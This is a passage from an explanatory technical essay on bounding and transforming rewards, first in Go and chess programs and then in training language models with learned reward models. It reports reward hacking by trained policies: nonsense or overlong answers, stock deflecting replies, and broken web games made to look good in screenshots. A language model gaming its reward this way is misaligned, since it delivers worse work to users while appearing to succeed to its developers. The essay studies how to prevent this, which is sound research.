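| Wins out of 200 | 200 | 194 |
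| Average margin in reviewed wins | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Reviewed wins without slack moves | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The two programs used different networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aiming for points, but tests with SAI alone do. When its strongest networks played White against the weak opponent and maximised only their winning chance, they won 97.2% of games by an average of 7.5 points. With the setting from the table, they won 96.5% by an average of 16.6 points, so most of the extra margin came with almost no drop in the win rate.

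A match against Oh Chimin, a 7-dan amateur of about professional strength, also suggests that a player can win by a small margin despite being much stronger. SAI, maximising only its winning chance, won an even game by 2.5 points. It then won with handicaps of 2 and 4 points in its opponent's favour. At 6 points it lost one game and won one. Morandin and colleagues believe that it started giving points away at move 20 of the first game.

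### Dynamic komi and SAI

Before neural networks took over, developers of Go programs tried to avoid slack moves with a method called dynamic komi, which adjusts the bonus points (komi) used in the program's search. If the program is far ahead, the search gives the opponent a larger bonus, so the game looks close. If it is far behind, the search gives the program a bonus instead. Each point then has a noticeable effect on the estimated chance of winning. The method moves the steep part of the curve to the current position, but it requires knowing how the winning chance depends on komi.

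SAI learns this relationship. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) introduced the approach on a 7×7 board, with the aim of winning by larger margins while still focusing on the win. For each position, the network predicts two numbers, α and β, and calculates

winning chance with x bonus points = σ(β(α + k + x)).

Here α is the expected lead on the board and k is the komi from the player's point of view, which is negative for Black. The steepness β measures how sharply the winning chance responds to points. It is low early in the game, when the lead is uncertain, and high near the end.

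A single game gives one result at one komi, which is not enough to determine a whole curve. Morandin and colleagues therefore started some training games from the middle of earlier ones and adjusted the komi so that both sides had about equal chances. On the 7×7 board, they could not get accurate estimates without this step. They mention an alternative in which a network predicts a separate winning chance for each of 41 handicaps, but object that one game is too little evidence to train 41 outputs.

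SAI can then average the winning chance over a range of imaginary bonuses. Two settings between 0 and 1 fix the ends of this range, where 0 means the actual game and 1 means a bonus that would make the game even. The table shows the effect of a slack move that reduces a 10-point lead to 8, if β is 1.

| Settings | Value with a lead of 10 | Value with a lead of 8 | Cost of the slack move |
|---|---|---|---|
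| 0 and 0: actual winning chance | 0.99995 | 0.99966 | 0.0003 |
| 1 and 0: average over the whole range | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 1: always an even game | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

SAI has to use the same bonuses for all the moves it compares. If it rebalanced the game after each move, every move would look equally good. SAI therefore calculates the range of bonuses once, at an earlier position, and uses it for all the positions that follow.

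Aiming for more points lowers the chance of winning by an amount that depends on the opponent. These results are for SAI's three strongest networks playing White, with margins averaged over the games they won.

| Settings | Wins against weak network | Average margin | Wins against itself | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| 1 and 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
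| 1 and 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |

Against an equal opponent, the greediest setting lost far more games and didn't produce the largest margins. When it played against itself as Black, which is at a disadvantage with a komi of 7.5, its share of wins fell from 30.0% to 0.5%. One would expect this if it took risks for points it didn't need and misjudged lost positions as even.

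A simple fix was for SAI to aim for points only after its estimated winning chance passed 70%. As Black against itself with settings of 1 and 0.5, it then won 28.7% of games, compared with 0.8% when it aimed for points throughout. Its average winning margin was 5.9 points higher than when it never aimed for points. The networks differed considerably, so small differences in these figures mean little.

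### KataGo's bounded score term

KataGo adds a reward for points to the reward for winning. If x is the final margin, it maximises the average of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search starts, and c sets the weight of points. Wu began training with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

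The arctangent is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid. On a 19×19 board with c = 0.4, finishing 10 points above the expected margin adds 0.123, while going from 40 to 50 points above it adds only 0.020. The second term stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win (at least 0.6) is worth more than any loss (at most −0.6). KataGo may still trade some winning chance for points. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so the first 10 extra points are worth about as much as 6 percentage points.

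Re-centring the curve at x₀ has much the same purpose as dynamic komi. If the curve stayed centred on zero, an extra point would count about 1/29 as much for a player 100 points ahead as for one in an even game. KataGo moves the centre to 100 in this case, which makes the curve steepest there.

Wu compressed the score so that KataGo would seek simple, likely gains without chasing large, unlikely ones. Suppose a move has a 5% chance of gaining 100 points and otherwise loses 3. It gains 2.15 points on average but lowers the score term by an average of 0.020, so KataGo would reject it unless it improved the chance of winning. Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with handicaps.

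Wu did not test KataGo without the score term, so its effect on playing strength is unclear. He did test a version that was not trained to predict the final margin and the owner of each point on the board. After about two days of training, this version had an Elo rating of 1139, compared with 1329 for the full program. The full program would have reached 1139 with about 40% less training.

This finding shows that margins can help a network learn, whether or not the program tries to maximise them. A win or loss gives only one noisy signal for a whole game. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the game's result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong prediction about who would own that corner does. Morandin and colleagues doubt that the score would work as the reward, because one point can change the winner and make training unstable. KataGo avoids that problem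 by keeping the game's result as its main reward.

### Chess programs that have already won

A chess program with a nearly certain win can play aimlessly, because a move towards checkmate barely improves its estimated chance of winning. If this continues, the game can end in a draw, which a player can claim after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Programs that use minimax usually avoid this by scoring a quick checkmate above a slow one.

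Leela Chess Zero's developers added an output to its network that estimates how many moves remain. When the program is clearly winning, the search adds a small bonus to moves that should shorten the game, and when it is clearly losing, to moves that should prolong it. A cap keeps the bonus from outweighing a large difference in winning chance. The number of moves left is a third measure, alongside winning chance and margin. It suits chess better than a count of pieces because giving up a piece is often the fastest way to win.

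In an odds game, a chess program starts without one of its pieces. A network that has learned by playing itself rates this position as almost lost, so it gives all its moves nearly the same low score. Leela's developers added a setting that shifts its estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing to allow for a weaker opponent. This widens the differences between the moves' scores, making it easier for the program to choose between them.

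### Whether the lost points matter

If only the result counts, a slack move in a won game is not a mistake. A player who is 20 points ahead should give up 5 to remove a small risk of losing. Wu observes that strong players in many strategy games choose simple moves when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. Maximising the chance of winning on an S-shaped curve leads to the same choices. With a steepness of 0.5 per point, a sure lead of 5 wins 92% of the time, while an even chance of 0 or 10 wins 75%. When the player is behind, a sure deficit of 5 wins 8% and an even chance of 0 or −10 wins 25%. A program that maximised its average margin would rate the two options equally in both cases, and SAI's losses against itself show how much this can hurt a program's results.

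The argument assumes that the program estimates its winning chances accurately. If the program overlooks a threat and loses 10 points, it still wins if it was ahead by 15, but not if it was ahead by 5. A larger margin therefore protects against moderate errors of this kind, but not against very large ones. Hu and colleagues mention adversarial programs that beat KataGo by provoking serious blunders, even though KataGo already gives some weight to points.

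Margins are also useful to a player who is losing to a weaker opponent. SAI's networks played White against the weak network, which started with two black stones on the board. White received 6 extra points to partly make up for this. Two of the three networks won less than 5% of these games when they maximised their winning chance. When they chose moves as if they had a bonus that brought them halfway to an even game, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, and none of them gained any more from playing as if the game were fully even. Results were inconsistent in games with smaller handicaps.

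These gains were in the number of wins, so they do not show that margin is a better objective than winning. They suggest that the original winning chances were wrong for that opponent. A network trained on games against itself estimates its chances against an equally strong player, who would rarely lose a large lead. A weaker player might, so keeping the score close improves the chance of winning. The gap between Lichess's and Stockfish's figures for a one-pawn lead has a similar cause. Estimates calibrated to the actual opponent would reduce the need for a points bonus. They would not stop slack moves in positions that even a weak opponent could no longer win, and a player who wants to learn the best endgame moves would still need a program that counts points.

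## Compressing or clipping a learned reward while training a language model

The developer of a language model has no game score to check the reward model against, and so has to rely on it. The main argument for limiting the reward model's scores is that the highest ones are probably the least accurate, and may reflect a mistake rather than an exceptional answer.

### Why very high scores are suspect

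A reward model often errs even on pairs like those it learned from. The one Fu and colleagues trained picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Training can then take the policy far from anything in the reward model's data. In one of their runs with no limit on the reward, a user asked for the contents of a presentation on chip design in aerospace and defence, and the policy replied with "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads".

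A simple model with invented numbers shows how quality can fall as the score rises. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an error. The errors are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses and 2 for the other 1%, which are of an unusual kind that was rare in the reward model's training data.

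| Score | Share of unusual responses at this score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.27 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.29 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 6 | over 99% | 1.21 |
| 10 | over 99% | 2.00 |

Quality rises with the score up to about 3.6. Above that, most of the scores result from large errors, and average quality drops by half before slowly recovering. Capping the score at 3.6 would remove the incentive to raise it from 3.6 to 6, but it would also give too little credit to the few ordinary responses that deserve a higher score. The right cap depends on how common the unusual responses are and how large their errors are, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

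Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used the term overoptimisation for the decline in true performance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, summarise the finding that true performance begins to fall if training lets the KL divergence from the starting model grow too large. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed setting a threshold for each reward and treating it as a constraint on training. Wang and colleagues object that finding this threshold requires queries to the true measure of quality. Developers who could easily make those queries would have less need for a reward model.

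### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is the usual protection against errors in the reward model, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail. This means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does under a power law such as 1/x³ but not under a normal distribution.

The proof builds a policy that behaves like the reference model almost all the time, but with probability c/t writes a response that scores above some high threshold t. This raises the average score by about c or more, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

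(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(score > t)),

where P is the probability under the reference model. The table gives the full cost for c = 10.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost, power law 1/t³ | KL cost, exponential e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in average score stays at 10 or more. The same is true for a larger c, so some policies have an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the reference model, since they nearly always behave exactly like it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when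 it becomes a target.

They also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as λ falls to zero. The invented example above meets these conditions, but the result is of little practical help there, because average quality passes its earlier peak only at scores above 12, which about one response in five billion would reach.

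A reward with a fixed range has no tail. If it lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so at a KL divergence of 0.0003 the average can rise by at most about 0.012. Kwa and colleagues accordingly note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

However, the bound must apply to each response. If a developer instead applies a sigmoid to the average reward, the sigmoid is nearly flat once that average is high, and the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence to almost zero. Because of the heavy tail, the policy can do this while keeping a huge average reward, so all the near-optimal policies are no better than the reference model.

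A worthless trick that scores above every honest response still does after the scores pass through a sigmoid. Suppose the trick scores 1,000 points above a reference response, the best honest answer scores 5 above it, and λ is 0.005. By the formula for the ideal policy, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the trick against the honest answer by e^199,000. Training on the sigmoid scores multiplies them by 3.8, so a trick that was rare stays rare. But on a hard prompt, where the best honest answer only equals the reference, the sigmoid scores still multiply the trick's odds by e^100. A bound therefore helps most on prompts where honest answers can score close to the upper bound.

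Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

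If errors in language reward models usually have light tails, overoptimisation needs another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suggest it is that errors depend on response quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors only on responses of middling quality, within one standard deviation of the average. With their numbers, a response scoring above 6 is more than a million times as likely to be a middling one with an error that raises its score as to be an outstanding one. Optimising for still higher scores then produces responses no better than the top of the middling range. Errors of this sort are a stronger reason to limit the scores of current reward models than the heavy-tail theorem is.

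### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from a goal for training. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they want a policy that writes what the reference model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times its chance of being good. Raising that chance to the power 1/λ adjusts how strongly the policy favors good responses. The resulting policy is optimal for training with a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being good, which is log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model.

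The slopes show how this reward treats a small improvement at different heights.

| Score relative to the reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Slope of the log-sigmoid | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

With the log-sigmoid, scoring above the reference can add at most 0.69 to the transformed reward. Below the reference, each further point lost lowers the transformed reward by almost a full point, without limit. A policy trained on the log-sigmoid therefore has much more to gain by improving its worst answers than its best. With the plain sigmoid, improving an answer four points below the reference adds as little as improving one four points above.

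To test the log-sigmoid, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, using many values of λ. Their reward models had 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock reply like "I can't answer that". They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with a prompted PaLM 2. In both evaluations, the log-sigmoid did better than the raw score at every KL distance.

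The scores changed as expected from the slopes, with fewer very low and very high scores. Policies trained on raw scores had also learned shortcuts that the reward models scored highly. They often formatted helpful answers as lists and answered sensitive questions by telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The log-sigmoid made both shortcuts much less common.

These tests count wins, so they can show that more answers became good but would barely register a loss of excellent ones. For helpfulness, the larger reward model counted a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's 85th percentile, the same score at which the training reward levels off. Other percentiles gave consistent results. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it may share some of its errors.

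Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, since it leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw score.

### Preference as reward

Fu and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm and call the method Preference As Reward, or PAR. Their main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. After fine-tuning it on preferred responses, they trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, with a KL weight of 0.005.

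The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of instructions. The win rates below correct for judges' preference for long answers. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
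| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clip to running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

Fu and colleagues subtracted points for long responses before applying any transformation, but training on the untransformed score still made the model collapse almost completely. They count the log-sigmoid among the failures because its win rate fell as its proxy reward kept rising. Even so, the model trained with the log-sigmoid did much better than the one trained without a transformation, finishing close to the starting model on one benchmark and slightly above it on the other.

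They also tried three ways of improving the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. The other two methods, separating out the effect of length and penalising large scores while training the reward model, both ended with a win rate of 0%.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests an interpretation of the successful treatments, though this is an inference and not a result of the experiment. Where a transformation has slope f′, a small difference in raw score has the same effect as it would with no transformation and a KL weight of λ/f′. With λ = 0.005, the sigmoid gives an effective weight of 0.02 for scores near the reference, 0.11 three points above it and 0.75 five points above it. The KL penalty thus does little to stop the policy from improving weak answers, but it restrains further gains more strongly as scores rise.

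Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. Because it is linear, it acts like a stronger KL penalty at every score. If the scores spanned 20 points, the effective KL weight would be 0.1. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL weight to 0.1 with untransformed rewards also reduced hacking. The sigmoid reached about the same proxy reward as that stronger penalty but had a higher win rate, perhaps because a uniform penalty also slows improvements to poor answers. The sigmoid also stayed robust in a second epoch of training, while min–max scaling and the averaged reward models did not. Min–max scaling has no flat part, so a higher score always increases the reward.

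### Fixed ceilings and moving bands

The clip's failure is surprising because a simpler clip worked. When Fu and colleagues capped rewards at a fixed ceiling, for example with min(r, 5), the policy hacked the reward less, and lowering the ceiling reduced the hacking further.

The likely explanation, which they did not test, is that the clipping limits rise with the policy's average score. Suppose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the limits are 1 and 3. If training raises the average to 8, the limits become 7 and 9. A response that scores 9 then gets a reward two points higher than one that scores 7, just as it would without clipping. With a fixed ceiling of 5, both would get the same reward, and only the KL penalty would affect the choice between them.

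If scores are roughly normal, about two-thirds of responses lie inside the moving band at any time, so a slightly higher score nearly always brings a slightly higher reward. The band protects training from sudden outliers but not from steady drift, and the same is true of rescaling by a running mean and standard deviation.

The training curves are consistent with this account. With the raw score, the rescaled score, the moving clip and the log-sigmoid, hacking began when the proxy reward reached about 6. Runs with the sigmoid or min–max scaling never passed that level. But the moving clip also had a lower limit and a width that changed during training, so comparing it with a fixed ceiling varies several things at once. A better test would compare a fixed band with a moving band of the same width.

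A reward with a ceiling can still work badly if its curve is steepest in the wrong place. Fu and colleagues tried σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)), which has the same limits as the sigmoid but is steepest three points above the reference. A small gain there counts about 2,000 times as much as one at the reference. Policies trained on it improved slowly at first and later hacked the reward. Earlier, the judge's win rate had stopped tracking the reward model's predictions at about 1.4 points above the reference, so this curve rewarded gains most in a range where scores were already misleading.

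The sigmoid also did significantly worse when rewards were measured from zero instead of from the reward of a reference response, though one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for the log-sigmoid, even though the two groups used different models, reward models and curves.

### How far the evidence for the sigmoid goes

The sigmoid mainly prevented quality from collapsing, rather than raising its peak. When Fu and colleagues compared the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from each run, the sigmoid's win rate was 69.4% and the untransformed reward's was 70.5%. Stopping the untransformed run at the right moment would have worked just as well. But finding that moment requires a reliable judge of quality, because the proxy reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall. A developer without such a judge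 has good reason to prefer a method that can safely run for longer.

The theoretical support for the sigmoid is weaker than it appears. According to one theorem, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy's updates among increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. This cannot be right as stated, because multiplying the sigmoid by 0.01 gives another such function and cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000. The appendix proves a narrower result. If the reward is randomly set to 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and to 0 otherwise, using the probability itself as the reward reduces the variance. This is true, but it gives no reason to choose the sigmoid over another curve.

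A second theorem limits the variance of total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², but this limit is infinite at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 1. Bounding the reward still limits its variance, because any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

Fu and colleagues have also changed their advice about the lower end of the scale. In the ICML 2025 version, they recommended only an upper bound on the reward, but in the January 2026 revision they recommended a lower bound too. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound. The experiments don't show whether that is why it did worse, because its reference was also higher, at the 85th percentile instead of an average response, so it levelled off later.

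The figures in the table come from one small model and one language-model judge. Fu and colleagues name Llama3-8B as their other base model, which is still small by current standards. They also report that PAR resisted hacking for an epoch when they trained Gemma2-2B on a second dataset.

With GRPO in place of PPO, they saw no reward hacking even without a transformation. The win rate fell late in training, but so did the proxy reward. Applying the sigmoid helped only slightly. They credit GRPO's normalisation of scores within each group, and also mention that GRPO has no critic that large rewards could disturb. The second explanation seems more promising, because rescaling by a running mean and standard deviation did not prevent hacking under PPO.

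### Bounded rewards that policies still hacked

*CogEvol* (2026), a technical report from CogEvol Inc. and Tsinghua University, describes a larger model trained with GRPO that hacked its reward even though every judge's score had an upper limit. The report's models write slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, graded the pages on five-point scales.

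In an early version of the reward, every component used only static images of the page. A model with 27 billion parameters learned to make educational games that looked attractive in a screenshot but did not work. On a stricter test, which opens each page in a browser and operates its controls, the games' score fell from 54.6 out of 100 before this stage of training to 18.8 after it.

The team confirmed the cause with a smaller model of 4 billion parameters. They kept the starting checkpoint, data and schedule the same and changed only the reward, adding the browser test and giving a score of zero to any page that failed it outright. Game scores rose by 5.8 points with the new reward, after falling by 12.1 with the old one.

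Compressing the old scores could not have fixed this. The games earned high marks because the judges saw only the opening screen, and any increasing function would have left a good-looking broken game above a plain working one. The upper limit on each mark limited the size of any single error, but the errors were common and easy to produce, so a policy could gain from them on almost every game.

Scoring failed pages as zero is a harsh clip at the bottom of the scale. A person rating 18 such pages gave 13 of them some credit, though the average for the group was only 0.32 out of 5. The team accepts this disagreement with the rater because partial credit for pages that don't work would train the policy to make more of them.

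### Scores that crowd the top of the scale

A ceiling shrinks or removes the difference in reward between good and very good responses. Suppose two responses score 6 and 8 points above the reference. With a KL weight of 0.005, the sigmoid multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by only about 1.5, while a fixed ceiling at 5 gives it no advantage. This does little harm if the reward model is wrong about the difference, but if it is right, training misses a real improvement.

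Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which has heavy tails. Forcing the reward into a fixed range would remove the agent's incentive to pursue enormous gains or avoid enormous losses. For a language model, the problem should grow as the policy improves, because more of its answers will score far above the starting model's. A developer could choose better reference responses during training, but a reference that rises with the policy restores the incentive to keep raising the score, much as the moving clip seems to have done.

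Judges' scores can hit a ceiling even without compression or clipping. When the CogEvol team's judges had no description of an ordinary or a good page, their marks clustered near the top of the scale. In a set of 500 pages from a 27-billion-parameter model, the average mark for scientific correctness was 4.88 out of 5, and 91% of pages got full marks. If marks were independent, all eight attempts in a GRPO group would tie at 5 nearly half the time (0.91⁸ = 0.47), and that criterion would then contribute nothing to training. For its slides, the team added small random amounts to the advantages so that ties would still produce a training signal, but that signal moves the policy in no particular direction.

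A later transformation cannot separate pages with the same mark, so the team rewrote the judges' instructions and described what each mark should mean. The average for scientific correctness fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

Spreading out the scores is useful only if the new differences are real. To check this, the team compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 128 pages, made up of eight attempts at each of eight prompts by each of two sizes of model.

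| Correlation with human ratings | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, judges only | 0.672 | 0.741 |
| Linear correlation, judges only | 0.609 | 0.715 |
| Rank correlation, full reward | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Linear correlation, full reward | 0.620 | 0.675 |

The rank correlation is more informative because it depends only on the order of the pages. Spreading the old marks further apart with a strictly increasing function would not have changed it, so its rise means that the judges now order the pages more as people do.

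The evidence is modest. With 128 pages, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, although using the same pages for both sets of instructions makes the comparison more precise. The team also chose among candidate instructions by their agreement with human ratings, so the reported improvement may partly come from fitting the instructions to these particular pages.

*CogEvol* also includes a small example of a ranking that reversed because a benchmark, EE-Eval, compressed scores before averaging them. EE-Eval compares an interactive page's behaviour with an approved design, then converts the page's score using a curve that flattens near 0 and 100. Over 127 topics, one of the team's models led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 57.96 to 57.60 before the conversion and trailed it by 93.68 to 94.01 afterwards. For this reason, the team ranks models by their unconverted averages.

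### When the training loss sets the spacing

The spacing between a reward model's raw scores can also reflect how the model learned more than how good the responses are. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) named an extreme form of this. If annotators rank several responses to each prompt, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit every ranking, it can give the same set of scores for every prompt.

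Suppose a reward model learns from rankings of four responses, its scores must lie between 0 and 5, and the loss is the sum of −log σ(difference) over all six pairs. The loss depends only on the order of the responses, so the same four scores, 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0, minimize it for every prompt. Four separate levels might be right for a short story request, but for a factual question with one correct answer and three equally wrong ones, a sensible scale would have one high score and three equally low ones.

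The permitted range also affects the spacing between scores. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the same loss is lowest when the four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The best two responses then tie, as do the worst two, even though the annotators ranked all four. Narrowing the range therefore creates the same ties that clipping would.

Real training seldom goes this far. It usually makes one pass through the comparisons and stops before the network fits them all, and a network that has to treat similar responses alike cannot score each set of four independently. Disagreement among annotators also helps to separate close pairs from clear ones, but the loss includes little of this information when most pairs have a single judgement. The raw gaps then depend partly on the loss, the range and the length of training, so a transformation that changes them may not distort anything that people expressed.

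## Adding compressed or clipped scores across several criteria

A developer who wants a language model to be good in several ways, such as helpful and harmless, usually scores each response on every criterion and adds the scores. Compressing each score before adding can change the order of the responses by total score, although it never changes their order on any single criterion.

The table shows four responses with invented scores on three criteria. A score above zero means that the response meets the criterion.

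| Response | Scores | Raw sum | Sum after a clip to [−5, 5] | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, −6 | 2 | 3 | 1.97 | −6.04 |
| B | −3, −3, 20 | 14 | −1 | 1.09 | −6.10 |
| C | 5, 5, −20 | −10 | 5 | 1.99 | −20.01 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 | −0.94 |

Clipping can help with a pair like A and B. A meets two criteria and B meets only one, but B has a much higher raw sum because of a single score of 20. Clipping the 20 to 5 puts A first. That is an improvement if the 20 is a scoring error, or if meeting a criterion by a wide margin is worth little more than just meeting it.

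The same clip does harm when comparing C and D. C fails the third criterion badly, while D meets all three by small margins. Raising C's −20 to −5 hides how bad the failure is and moves C ahead of D. A sum of log-sigmoids, which barely compress low scores, keeps D far ahead.

### Which rankings survive

The average of three scores equals the expected score of a lottery with three equally likely outcomes, so the result about lotteries applies. If every criterion gets the same transformation, only a straight line with a positive slope preserves every ranking. If the criteria get different transformations, these must all be straight lines with the same positive slope.

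Normalisation can break that last condition, although it is harmless for a single score. Suppose one response leads by 2 points on helpfulness and another leads by 4 points on harmlessness, so the second has the higher raw sum. If the standard deviations are 1 and 4, dividing each criterion's scores by its own standard deviation turns the leads into 2 and 1, and the first response then has the higher sum.

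If one response scores at least as high as another on every criterion, no increasing transformation of the scores can give it a lower total. But most hard choices involve a trade-off between criteria, and in those cases transforming the scores can change which response is selected, even with best-of-n sampling.

The zero point also matters more. Adding 5 to every score on the third criterion doesn't change the order of the raw sums, but under the log-sigmoid it turns the near-tie between A and B into a wide gap (−1.35 against −6.10).

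To add scores sensibly across criteria, we need to know how much a gain on one makes up for a loss on another, such as how much extra help would make up for a given harm. Separately trained reward models don't provide this, because their score gaps reflect only how reliably people would call one response more helpful, or more harmless, than another.

### Log-sigmoid sums as a logical AND

Wang and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by choosing a different goal. They want responses that are good, meaning preferred to a reference response, on every property. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the probabilities multiply:

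P(good on every property) = σ(r₁ − ref₁) · σ(r₂ − ref₂) · …

The logarithm of this product is the sum of the log-sigmoids, so training on that sum favours responses that are more likely to pass every test (a logical AND).

With reference scores of zero, D in the table has a 39% chance of being good on all three criteria, A has 0.24%, B has 0.22%, and C has about two chances in a billion. A gets almost no credit for meeting one more criterion than B, because both are nearly certain to fail at least one. A sum of plain sigmoids instead gives the expected number of criteria met, even if the judgements aren't independent. That number is 1.97 for A and 1.09 for B. Choosing between the two curves therefore means choosing whether to require every criterion or count how many are met.

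Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference from raw scores with two responses. The first has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and the second has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum (4.39). But the first has a 0.81 chance of being good on both properties and the second has a 0.45 chance, so with λ = 1 the log-sigmoid sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

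The independence assumption applies to a single prompt and response. Helpful responses can still be more harmful in general, but for a particular response, knowing whether a person finds it helpful must give no clue about whether that person finds it harmless. The assumption hardly matters in the example, because under any dependence the probability of being good on both properties is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the other. With ten properties at 0.9 each, however, the product is 0.35, while the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Overlapping criteria are a common source of dependence, and if two of them test nearly the same thing, multiplying their probabilities penalises the same fault twice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) similarly objects to treating criteria as an unordered list, and builds a graph of which criteria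 depend on which before combining the scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of log-sigmoids on helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same small PaLM 2 model and reward models as in their single-reward experiments. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best. They did not weight the log-sigmoids because the references already control the balance between the two properties. A lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties.

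The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the weighted sum, both in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. The best-of-n result is more informative because compressing a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Best-of-n also involves little reward hacking, so the gain probably comes from preferring balanced responses. The chosen responses tended to have similar scores on the two properties, while raw sums often selected responses that were strong on one and weak on the other. The test counts a response only if it passes on both properties, so the result shows that the method achieves its own goal, but not whether users would prefer a balanced response to one that is outstanding in one respect and slightly below standard in the other.

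### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve from the economics of consumption. The Inada conditions describe how much satisfaction a person might get from some good, such as bread:

- More bread always brings more satisfaction.
- Each extra piece adds less than the one before.
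- With unlimited bread, the value of another piece falls to zero.
- With almost no bread, the value of another piece grows without limit.

A standard function that meets these conditions is U(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), which becomes ln x when a = 1. A larger a makes the curve flatten faster. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use it only above a threshold τ, which marks a satisfactory score:

- transformed score = U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
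- transformed score = b · (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

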